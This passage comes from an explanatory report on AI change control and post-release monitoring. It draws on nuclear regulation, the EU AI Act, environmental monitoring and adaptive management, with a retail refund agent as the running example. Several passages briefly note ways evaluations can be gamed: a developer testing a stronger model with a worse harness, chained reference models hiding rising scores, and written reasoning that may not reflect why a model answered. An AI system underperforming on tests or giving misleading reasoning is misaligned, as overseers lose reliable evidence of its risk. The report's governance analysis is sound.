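The criteria about new types of accident and malfunction have no "minimal" allowance, which makes sense because nobody has yet estimated how bad the new event could be. The last criterion covers changes to the analysis itself, which can change the measured risk without changing the actual risk. For example, if the retailer's new AI checker misses half the wrong payouts, the measured error rate will halve even though customers receive just as many wrong payouts. An operator may alter part of its method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, and may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose.

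Many proposals are never evaluated against the eight criteria. Under the NRC's guidance, the operator first decides whether the rule applies, then screens the proposal, and then evaluates it if needed. The rule counts a proposal as a change only if it affects a safety-related function described in the report, how staff perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. For each change made without approval, the operator must record why none of the criteria applied. It must also send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every two years.

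### What counts as a minimal increase

The NRC (1998) described the rule's old test as whether the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which could catch even a trivial increase. It proposed asking instead whether the increase was more than minimal, and adopted that wording in its final rule (NRC, 1999).

The regulation does not give a figure for "minimal". For an accident's consequences, NRC staff suggested allowing an increase of up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to a second limit for some accidents. The refund agent can illustrate the arithmetic. It is expected to make 50 wrong payouts a month against a limit of 100, so the gap is 50 and the first change could add 5. The gap is then 45, so the next change could add 4.5. After ten such changes, the total would be

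100 − 50 × 0.9¹⁰ = about 83 wrong payouts a month.

The total can never reach 100 this way, because each step is a fraction of what remains. But ten "minimal" changes would use up about two-thirds of the safety margin. The NRC's reactor safety advisers said the staff had not sufficiently justified the 10% figure, although the industry had agreed to it, and asked for a fuller discussion of how to manage incremental changes.

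Their concern was reasonable because the baseline moves. Operators compare each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes changes they have already made under the same rule. An increase that one engineer accepts in March is therefore part of another engineer's starting point in June. The fixed limits still apply, but below them the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the increases.

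Operators also apply the test to their own changes, so a loose reading can go unnoticed for a long time. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the NRC's commissioners that in some areas the industry's practice differed from what the agency's staff expected. This is evidence that the two sides understood the rule differently, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately misused the rule or that accidents resulted. The regulator still saw a need to clarify the rule for experienced engineers with detailed safety reports. A software team with a one-page form will probably disagree more often about how to apply its screening rule.

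Instead of the eight criteria, operators can now use a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, an NRC guide that took effect in June 2026 accepts the method with some clarifications.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a shorter test for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that the concept comes from EU product-safety law, where official guidance says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a change has not affected.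 If regulators treat AI in the same way, a provider could do much of the new assessment by retesting only what the change affected.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the department only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor provided. This changes who gets an interview without altering the code or the training data.

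Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which the AI Office was still working on in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that can affect risk, and groups these into changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the people responsible for oversight. A retailer could use the same four headings on its screening form. The last is easy to forget, because reassigning the staff who review difficult refunds doesn't look like a change to the software.

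Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's legal duties. In the example, that would be the retailer, not the vendor. The same happens when a company gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for instance by using a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that filters job applicants. The original provider must normally give the new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But according to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the company making the change to tell the original provider about it.

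A change to one system can also cause harm in another that nobody has touched. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients on the ward afterwards. The second raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated as high-risk. The first system's maker recalibrates it, as its change control plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The ward system may now perform worse, because its makers tested it with the old ratings. Someone who screened only the first system could reasonably approve the update. A screening form should therefore include a question about which other systems use the output.

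According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated by its research service in October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Paying refunds is not a listed use, so the refund agent would probably fall outside these rules.

### A threshold based on training computation

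The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which many companies adapt for their own use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the company used more than a third as much training computation as the original developer.

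A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of a fixed number instead. The resulting threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and a hundredth of that for other general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) expects retraining on this scale to change a model significantly, but accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

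A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

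A test based on training computation cannot catch a change of tools or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). Neither change involves training, so both count as zero however much they alter the system's behaviour. OpenAI's two memory settings for GPT-5.6 Sol would also count as zero. The test is a poor guide to danger even when a company retrains a model, because training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computation.

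The Commission's threshold is meant only to decide who takes on a developer's legal duties. Many companies make small adjustments to models, and requiring full documentation from all of them would be wasteful. Training computation is also easier to measure than a "significant change". A company would be wrong to treat a result below the one-third threshold as a reason not to retest.

The one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it uses. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, material changes to tools or computing time can also require a new Model Report. A customer that adds tools to a system outside the high-risk categories has no equivalent duty, because tools don't count towards the threshold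 and the rule on substantial modification doesn't apply.

### Comparing a new model with one already assessed

A developer that releases many models can sometimes save work by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, the old model must be a "safe reference model". The developer must have fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent its Model Report to the AI Office, unless the model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in 2025. In either case, the developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

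The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer may disregard "minor increases" that do not materially raise the risk.
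- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

The developer must also allow a margin for uncertainty in the tests. If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. The developer may also skip the published summary of the Model Report and, if the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates.

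This is a sensible way to treat a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already studied. But it removes the independent tests based on the developer's judgement, and those tests are one of the main ways to find out that the judgement was wrong. The exemption for older models is also generous, since it applies even if nobody has ever assessed those models under the Code. It probably has little effect on the most capable new models, which score well above those of early 2025.

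The Code's glossary says that such comparisons are between single versions of a model, and that the same model with different tools can count as a different version. This matters because a model's score can depend heavily on its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did. A developer could make a stronger model look no better than its reference by testing it with a worse harness.

A greater danger arises when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the reference model solves 8% of a set of realistic break-in tasks, its successor solves 10%, and the developer calls the difference minor. If each successor then becomes the reference for the next, and the score keeps rising by two points, the fifth successor will solve 18%. The developer could truthfully report a two-point increase each time, although the score has more than doubled.

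The Code may already forbid this. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model excused from part of it arguably has not. But the Code also requires the full assessment before any model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions still counts as full. The AI Office could settle this by stating that a model that relied on these exemptions cannot serve as a reference for another.

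Chains would also make mistakes slower to correct. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. In a chain, the developer might argue that the six months for the third model begin only when the second loses its own status.

### How small changes add up

The refund agent can have the same problem even if no one releases a new model. Suppose the retailer approves any change to the agent's instructions that raises the rate of wrong payouts by no more than 20% compared with the version already running. The team makes five updates, each of which raises the rate by 15%.

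| Version | Wrong payouts a month | Increase over previous version | Increase over assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 50.0 | | |
| Update 1 | 57.5 | 15% | 15% |
| Update 2 | 66.1 | 15% | 32% |
| Update 3 | 76.0 | 15% | 52% |
| Update 4 | 87.5 | 15% | 75% |
| Update 5 | 100.6 | 15% | 101% |

All five updates pass, but together they double the failure rate (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) and take the agent over its limit of 100. If the retailer had compared each version with the assessed version, it would have stopped the second update.

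So the retailer, like the maker of the mole-checking app, should compare every update with the assessed version. The managers accepted the risk of that version, but nobody with the same authority has accepted the accumulated risk of the later ones. After a full reassessment, the managers can accept a new version, which becomes the baseline. If an update reduces errors, the team can make more changes later and still show that the agent is close to, or better than, the version the managers approved.

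The fixed baseline also makes deterioration easier to detect, because small increases add up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% increase from a rate of 1 in 20,000, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a test needs about 12 million tasks from each version. Detecting a doubling with the same chances of detection and false alarm takes about 370,000 tasks from each. Someone who compares only neighbouring versions has to detect the smaller difference every time, and will usually miss it.

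Even 370,000 tasks are too many for staff to check. The retailer could instead keep a set of difficult complaints on which the assessed version goes wrong about 5% of the time. With the same chances of success and false alarm, it would need about 340 of these complaints to detect a doubling to 10%. Staff need to work out the right answers only once, so the retailer could use the set to screen every change to the instructions. The result would not measure the error rate in real use, and errors on ordinary complaints may not rise in proportion. The people who write the instructions should not see the set, because they may improve the agent's answers to those complaints and little else.

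The retailer should save the assessed version's answers and scores, along with the instructions and settings that produced them, because the supplier may withdraw that version. If the assessors later make the test harder, they need to run the assessed version on the new test while it is still available, so that they have a baseline.

Schnurr tentatively proposes a further check for the AI Act, a periodic review of whether small updates have together become a substantial modification. The proposal appears in a series of papers for CERRE, a research centre whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series. Schnurr says regulators should weigh the check against the extra burden on companies. It would be useful even with a fixed baseline, because changes can interact in ways that the usual tests do not cover.

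Planners of roads and buildings call this problem project splitting. If a country requires an environmental impact assessment for any new road longer than ten kilometres, a developer that wants to build 16 kilometres could avoid the assessment by applying for four roads of four kilometres each, even though all four would affect the same valley. An authority can prevent this by treating the connected stretches as one project. A software team that releases its work every week may split a large change in the same way without intending to avoid an assessment.

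With a fixed baseline, the retailer's team gains nothing by splitting a large increase in errors into five small ones. But a test score will not reveal every combined effect. Access to earlier complaints and a new tool for changing delivery addresses may each be harmless alone, but together they could let a fraudster build up a convincing history and then redirect an expensive parcel. The retailer should therefore keep a single list of every change since the assessed version, including those that needed no new work, and the assessors should read the whole list before they approve the next change.

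## Monitoring the system and its uses after release

The retailer's list of changes covers only what its own staff did to the refund agent. To learn what customers, fraudsters and the supplier did, the retailer has to monitor the agent in use. Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a system's behaviour and effects after release. Environmental planners have recommended equivalent monitoring for decades, and some countries require it by law, but officials often fail to do it.

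### Where required monitoring did not happen

Portuguese municipalities must assess the environmental effects of the master plans that govern their land use. They must then monitor the actual effects every year, report the results publicly and send them to the national environment agency. Pacetti, Ramos and colleagues, in *Integrating monitoring systems*, looked for these annual reports from 12 municipalities in 2024, first online and then by email and telephone, and obtained one, from Paredes. Six municipalities, including Paredes, had written a broader report on the state of their planning, which a separate law requires about every four years. Two others were preparing their first reports of either kind, and four had none.

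Some officials may have monitored without documenting it. But the sample probably makes Portugal's record look better than it is, because the researchers chose only municipalities that had put their original assessments online.

The municipalities that did report seem to have used the data that was easiest to get. Their planning reports usually covered fewer environmental topics than the original assessments proposed. Almost every assessment proposed tracking forest fires, for example, but only four of the six municipalities did so. Five reports repeated population data, and several from 2018 still relied on the 2011 census.

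In England, the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, reported in 2023 on shortfalls in monitoring, evaluation and reporting after planning decisions. The UK government promised guidance, but noted that local planning authorities were short of capacity and did not think it "proportionate to make monitoring evaluations nationally accessible at this time". Researchers who want to know how often English predictions are correct therefore have to collect evidence from each authority separately. The UK government's *Environmental Outcomes Reports* sets out a plan to replace the whole assessment system, including monitoring.

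In the United States, NEPA does not require follow-up monitoring, so the actual impacts of projects stay undisclosed, as Karkkainen (2002) complained in *Toward a Smarter NEPA*. Bjorkland's *Monitoring* (2012), a student's scorecard of NEPA monitoring, reports that where agencies did monitor, the results showed that the impact statement had been wrong about the size of an effect, its direction, or both. That verdict is harsher than that of Culhane's team, which found few clear contradictions. Agencies may tend to monitor the projects they are least sure about, which would make the forecasts look worse than they are.

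The lack of monitoring matters most when an agency has relied on a promise instead of a study. An American agency can skip the full impact statement if it commits to measures that will keep the harm from being significant. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) advised agencies to set measurable performance standards for such measures and plan how to monitor them. It said that a measure's failure "calls into question the basis" for having skipped the statement. But the regulation behind the guidance called for monitoring only in "important cases", and the council let agencies decide which cases those were. An agency whose measures failed did not have to start again. The council suggested only that it consider a supplement if it still had decisions to make about the project. The regulation is no longer in force, and neither are the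 council's other rules.

Many AI assessments likewise depend on safeguards working as promised. A developer accepts a model with dangerous abilities because its safeguards block dangerous requests, and the retailer accepted its refund agent partly because a fraud filter checks every payout. Unless someone measures what the filter catches and misses, the managers are relying on an untested safeguard.

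### Why agencies neglect monitoring

*The Problem of Environmental Monitoring*, by the law professor Biber (2011), gives the fullest explanation. It distinguishes compliance monitoring, which checks whether a factory's pollution control works, from ambient monitoring, which measures the state of the river or the air. For the refund agent, checking that the fraud filter ran is compliance monitoring, while measuring how much fraud got through is closer to ambient monitoring. Companies have some reason to check their own compliance, since good results reflect well on them, but much less reason to measure the wider effects. A factory that shares a lake with ten others would pay for all the measurements itself, but it would share the credit for clean water and might be blamed for its neighbours' pollution.

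According to Biber, most of the trouble with monitoring arises because it has to continue for a long time without gaps and because outsiders find it hard to tell whether someone is doing it well.

Gaps in the data do more damage than their length suggests because data are often lost during the events that most need recording. A large flood can destroy the gauge that should have recorded it, so the surviving records make floods look smaller and rarer than they are. Similarly, if the retailer's logging failed whenever its servers were overloaded, it would lose the records of the hours when its fraud filter was most likely to fail.

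Anyone can check whether an agency has published a monitoring report, but few readers can tell whether the monitoring was good enough, for example whether the sample was big enough. In one case that reached a federal appeals court, the US ocean agency NOAA had worked out that it needed to study at least 300 dolphins of each species to judge the effects of a fishery, but it studied only 56 dolphins in total.

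Monitoring therefore loses funding when money is short. After the American environmental satellite programme ran over budget, Congress and the agencies cut the climate instruments first and protected the weather instruments, which bring benefits sooner. Monitoring also loses funding to the work an agency considers its main job. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, moved money meant for wildlife monitoring into issuing oil and gas permits.

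Agencies may also prefer not to know what monitoring would show. In the Coronado National Forest in Arizona and New Mexico, Forest Service staff inspected the grazing land every year or two for decades, stopped in the late 1970s and did not resume regular monitoring until the late 1990s. One likely reason is that they thought their time was better spent building relationships with ranchers. But Biber points out that environmental groups had just become much more able to sue, so inspection records could now be used as evidence against the agency. Managers of the Chesapeake Bay clean-up reported progress calculated by computer models, which looked better than the measurements from the water, and did not make clear where the figures came from. An AI company could do much the same by reporting benchmark scores when people ask about results in use.

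Biber argues from cases and theories of bureaucratic behaviour, and does not measure how common each motive is. He also writes about public agencies, so some of his points, such as the effect of judges deferring to an agency's experts, hardly apply to companies. The conflict between monitoring and an organisation's main purpose probably applies more strongly to companies, since a product team usually has targets for growth and none for finding its own mistakes. Evidence of harm can also help people who sue the company.

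Software lets the retailer record every task at almost no cost, but a company can collect enormous logs without anyone checking them. Researchers have also given monitoring less attention than it needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys each stage from planning to mitigation, but leaves monitoring and review for a possible later edition to keep the work manageable.

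### What to monitor, and who has the data

An operator needs to know how the model behaves, what it is connected to, what people use it for, and what harm it causes or nearly causes. Different organisations hold the data on each.

| What to monitor | Example for the refund agent | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Share of payouts that break the refund policy | The retailer has the agent's answers. The supplier may also have the reasoning behind them |
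| Its integration | The tools, permissions and filters around it | The retailer. The supplier sees only what passes through its servers |
| Its use | Share of complaints about other sellers' goods | The retailer. The supplier may see the complaint but not the order |
| Harms and near misses | Money lost, and bad payouts that the filter stopped | The finance and fraud departments, customers and banks |

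The retailer can find out which of its own refunds were wrong, but not those of other companies. The supplier may see traffic from thousands of companies and notice that the same odd sentence has begun to appear in complaints to fifty of them, but it can't tell whether any of those customers deserved a refund. Both would learn more by sharing what they know. The European Commission's Code of Practice suggests that developers agree with the companies that build on their models to share information about risk. It also warns that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer hears of it. The retailer and its supplier should agree in advance on what each will record, how long they will keep it, and whom they will tell.

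Near misses are useful because they are more common than successful attacks. Suppose the fraud filter stops 40 bad payouts a month and lets two through. If attacks double, the retailer will easily notice 80 blocked payouts, while four successful ones could be chance. A fall in blocked payouts is harder to interpret, because fraudsters may have given up or learned how to get past the filter. To tell which, the fraud department can send the filter some fraudulent test claims and see how many it stops.

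### The methods in Measure 3.5

The Code's main provision on monitoring is Measure 3.5. Developers that have signed the safety chapter must collect information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects that would help them judge whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Developers that run their own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must also monitor the model in those products.

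The measure lists 11 example methods, which fall into four groups according to where the information comes from:

- Users and people affected by the model can provide feedback, report problems anonymously, fill in incident forms and meet the developer regularly. They may notice harms that nobody thought to measure, but they can report only what they notice.
- Outside experts can look for faults through bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), community-run tests, public leaderboards and scientific studies that the developer supports. They are good at discovering what a model can do, and less good at finding out how often it does so in ordinary use.
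- Public traces of use turn up in software repositories, known malware, forums and social media. A developer can search these even when it has no logs.
- The developer's own records include logs of what goes in and out of the model, reports of people breaking the terms of use, and things only the developer can see, such as a model's hidden chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

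The last of these could help with the refund agent. If the agent's reasoning shows that it nearly paid an angry customer against the policy and then declined, the retailer has found a near miss that the answer alone would not show. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect why a model gave its answer, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence that the agent is working properly than a suspicious one is that something is wrong.

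Developers must normally also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including one with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

The measure calls for "appropriate" monitoring, and developers need only take the 11 methods into account. It does not specify how many conversations to examine, how often, or how large a change the monitoring should be able to detect. A developer with a feedback button and a weekly search of social media might believe in good faith that it complies, and an outsider would find its efforts as hard to judge as Biber's readers find river surveys. It would help if each developer stated the smallest increase in harm that its monitoring would probably detect within, say, three months.

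### Private conversations and published weights

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a developer that reads their conversations to look for harm may itself harm them by invading their privacy. Many business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete their data quickly or never store it. These contracts protect confidential information, but they may leave the developer knowing least about how its system is used in hospitals, banks and law firms, where mistakes are especially serious.

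The retailer can reduce the conflict by giving reviewers only the complaint, the order and the refund policy, since they don't need the customer's name to judge a payout. It also has to decide when to delete the records. If it deletes everything after 90 days, it can't investigate a mistake that a customer discovers only when checking their account after four months. It could keep the audited sample for a year and delete the rest sooner.

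A developer with millions of users can use software to review their conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which an AI model summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar ones together. Analysts see a group only if it includes enough different people. This works well for tracking common uses, such as whether more people have started asking for medical advice. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides anything that only a handful of people do, which may well include the most dangerous misuse. To find those cases, the developer needs separate detectors that examine individual conversations.

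Developers that publish their model's weights cannot see most of its use, because anyone can run a copy on their own machines without sending logs back. These developers can still learn from public traces of use, user reports and outside research. They can also count downloads, but a single download may serve a million people or none. Cloud companies that host the model see some of the traffic, but they are bound by their own privacy contracts.

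The Code suggests, as a possible safeguard, that developers withhold the weights at first and widen access gradually as monitoring results come in. During that period, the developer can observe how people use the hosted model. These observations will probably understate misuse after the weights are released, because only people who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

### Finding out what has drifted

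The retailer can detect drift by rerunning a fixed set of test complaints, checking a random sample of real tasks, and comparing the agent with a baseline, such as the staff who still handle some refunds. Each method misses something, but together they give a good idea of what caused the drift.

| Errors on the fixed test | Errors in real use | Errors by staff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
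| Up | Up | Unchanged | The agent has changed, perhaps because of a new build |
| Unchanged | Up | Unchanged | The agent is meeting cases that the test lacks |
| Unchanged | Up | Up | Complaints have become harder for everyone, as in a wave of fraud |
| Up | Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent has become worse at cases that are now rare |

Complaints about independent sellers' goods would produce the second row.

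Staff should run the fixed test through the same software that customers use, with the same settings. They should run it several times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days.

A dispute from 2023 shows why monitoring records need to include a model's answers as well as its scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The March version recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime, and the June version only 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much less intelligent.

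Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. The June version had mostly switched to guessing that numbers were not prime. It had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when pasted in directly. The researchers had counted that as a failure without checking whether the code itself was right. When the researchers later added 500 numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. That is still a large fall, to about the level of random guessing, but much smaller than the near-total collapse in the first results.

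The objection was correct about what the study could prove, but a change in behaviour alone can harm a customer. A company whose software passed GPT-4's code straight to another program would have found its product broken in June, however capable the model was. The distinction between behaviour and ability matters more for deciding how to respond, because the formatting marks needed a small repair to the customer's software, while a real loss of ability would have been a reason to reassess the model.

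The performance of people who work with an AI system can also drift. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

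A hospital that monitored only the software would have missed this, even though its risk assessment might well assume that a doctor will catch what the software overlooks. The finding also matters when staff performance is the baseline. If the retailer's staff handle fewer refunds each year and get worse at it, the agent will look better by comparison even if it hasn't improved.

### How many payouts to check

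Suppose the retailer's staff review 100,000 randomly chosen tasks. If the agent's true error rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, they will find 10 wrong payouts on average, but chance alone could easily make it 7 or 13. They need an alarm level high enough that chance seldom reaches it. When the average is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding 16 or more as

P(X ≥ 16) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ ÷ k!, summed over k from 0 to 15.

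If the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 10, an alarm set at 16 errors has about a 5% chance of going off when the error rate hasn't changed. If the error rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, λ becomes 20 and the alarm has about an 84% chance of going off.

This alarm tests whether the agent has broken the limit. It is much less useful for noticing that the agent has become worse than its assessors expected, which was 1 wrong payout in 20,000 tasks. An alarm at 10 does that better:

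| True error rate | Average found in 100,000 tasks | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (as expected) | 5 | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 10 | 54% | 5% |
| 148 in a million (with other sellers' goods) | 14.8 | 92% | 41% |
| 1 in 5,000 (twice the limit) | 20 | 99.5% | 84% |

With the same 100,000 reviews, the lower alarm would catch the drift towards other sellers' goods 92% of the time instead of 41%, and would give a false alarm 3% of the time when the agent was performing as expected. The retailer can use both levels, looking for a cause at ten wrong payouts and treating 16 as good evidence that the agent is over its limit.

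The difficulty is the labour, because 100,000 reviews at three minutes each take 5,000 hours. The monthly audit of 10,000 tasks would take ten months to reach that number, and by then the drift would have caused about 475 wrong payouts beyond the retailer's limit.

Staff can get the same information from fewer reviews by skipping tasks that cannot contain the error, such as refusals when they are looking for wrong payouts. If the agent pays in 40% of cases, a random sample of 40,000 payouts will contain, on average, as many wrong ones as a random sample of 100,000 tasks, and will take 2,000 hours to check. The retailer would need a separate sample of refusals to find out whether the agent is turning away honest customers.

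An AI checker could save more time. Suppose it reads all 400,000 payouts in a month and flags 2% of them as doubtful, including 90% of the wrong ones. Staff would then review 8,000 payouts, which would take 400 hours. But the 90% is an estimate, and the actual rate can change over time. A wording that leads the agent to make a mistake may also lead the checker to miss it. Staff would therefore have to keep reviewing a random sample of the payouts that the checker passed.

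### Harms too rare to count

Counting works for wrong payouts because they are frequent and each one does limited damage. The refund agent could do much more harm by giving a customer's home address, which it can read in their orders, to a violent former partner who pretends to be that customer.

Suppose the assessors think this will happen once in 10 million tasks, or about once every ten months. To distinguish that rate from double the rate as reliably as with the wrong payouts, the retailer would need 100 million tasks, which would take more than eight years. If the rate had doubled, about 20 people would have been put in danger by then. The managers could learn little from a year without a case, because the chance of such a year is 30% at the expected rate and still 9% at twice that rate. The count would also be unreliable, because victims might never learn how their attacker found them.

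When a harm could kill thousands of people, nobody can wait for a second case to estimate how often it happens. Having no recorded cases is equally consistent with a tiny risk and with one that has been growing since people gave the model better tools.

Monitors therefore need to watch for the events that would have to happen first. The retailer can count attempts to obtain addresses, check that the order tool still hides them from the agent's replies, and have staff pose as impostors. If 300 attempts all fail, the chance that an attempt of that kind succeeds is probably below 1%, by the same 3/n rule. A model developer can similarly rerun its break-in tasks with each powerful new public harness, search forums for new ways around its safeguards, and measure how many known attacks its filters still stop.

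These checks show whether the protections are working, but not how likely the harm is, which also depends on how many people try and how skilled they are. Staff also have to keep inventing new attempts, since an impostor who fails with one story will try another.

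## Acting on what monitoring shows

Suppose the retailer's staff review 100,000 tasks and find 16 wrong payouts, which is good evidence that the refund agent is over its limit. The engineers suspect the supplier's latest build, the fraud department suspects a new trick, and the sales department wants to wait for more data. If nobody decided beforehand what the retailer would do at 16 wrong payouts, waiting is the easiest thing to agree on. Adaptive management should prevent this, because managers write down what they expect and change course when the results differ, but few have succeeded in doing it.

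### How rarely managers complete the cycle

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles that discussed adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation. Only 61 claimed to put it into practice, and these described 54 separate projects. Of those projects, 27 gave quantitative results, and 13 compared their results with an explicit model of how the ecosystem worked. The paper's abstract describes these 13 as the projects with published monitoring data, which is a looser criterion. Most of the 13 had run for ten years or less.

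These counts probably miss some successes. The search covered articles in English up to October 2011, so it would not have found park managers who improved their methods for years and reported only to their own agency. Another 58 articles described projects at the planning stage, and some of those projects may have matured since. Still, Westgate and colleagues think successful projects really are rare, and people who have tried to run them agree.

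In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Carl Walters, who developed adaptive management with Holling, wrote that he knew of about 100 attempts to use it. Most never ran an experiment, and the handful that did had serious trouble with monitoring. He blamed a lack of monitoring funds, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme. A legal duty doesn't necessarily help. California law required an adaptive approach to the state's marine reserves, and many people took part in choosing the sites. But in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters saw little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves were doing any good.

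Other researchers have made longer lists of causes. In 2011 Craig Allen and Lance Gunderson named nine, including managers who suppress surprises and managers who keep planning instead of acting. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, counted the obstacles mentioned in 65 papers on wildlife. Of those with empirical support, 73% concerned the management process, such as vague goals, too few staff or poor leadership. Laws and institutions accounted for 14%, and the complexity of the ecosystem for 13%. How often authors mention an obstacle does not measure how much damage it does, but the figures suggest that the ecosystem's complexity is seldom the main obstacle.

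Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, argue that these failures are predictable from what institutions reward. A manager who admits that nobody knows which policy works, and then tests one, will take the blame if the test goes badly, while a manager who follows procedure is safe and eventually gets promoted. They describe restoration programmes that have collected data for years without writing down rival hypotheses or deciding which result would change the policy. Their article is an essay from experience with no new data, but it fits the count by Månsson and colleagues, since institutions control staffing, goals and leadership. An AI company has the same incentives. If a product manager pauses a profitable system because of an ambiguous alarm, everyone can see the lost revenue but not the harm the pause prevented.

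### Setting duck-hunting rules every year

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to regulate duck hunting since 1995, in one of the longest-running programmes of its kind. The programme began with a disagreement among biologists. Some thought hunting deaths were additive, so each duck shot in autumn meant one fewer in spring. Others thought they were compensatory, because many of those ducks would have died over the winter anyway, or because the survivors had more food. If the second group was right, the Service could safely allow much more hunting.

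The Service did not wait for the biologists to agree. Its scientists combined the two hypotheses about survival with two about reproduction to make four models of the mallard population, and gave each model an equal weight, as *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) recounts. The weight is the probability that a model is the best of the four. Every year the managers then went through the same steps, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) sets out:

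1. They choose a set of hunting rules from a short preset list, now closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal. Each set fixes the length of the season and the number of birds a hunter may take. Scientists have already calculated which set would give the largest harvest over the long term for each combination of duck numbers, habitat conditions and model weights.
2. Each model predicts how many ducks there will be the next spring under the chosen rules.
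3. Crews count the ducks and ponds from the air, and other staff put bands on birds and survey hunters.
4. The scientists raise the weight of models that predicted well, lower the weight of those that predicted badly, and start again.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ the sum of (old weight × likelihood) over all the models,

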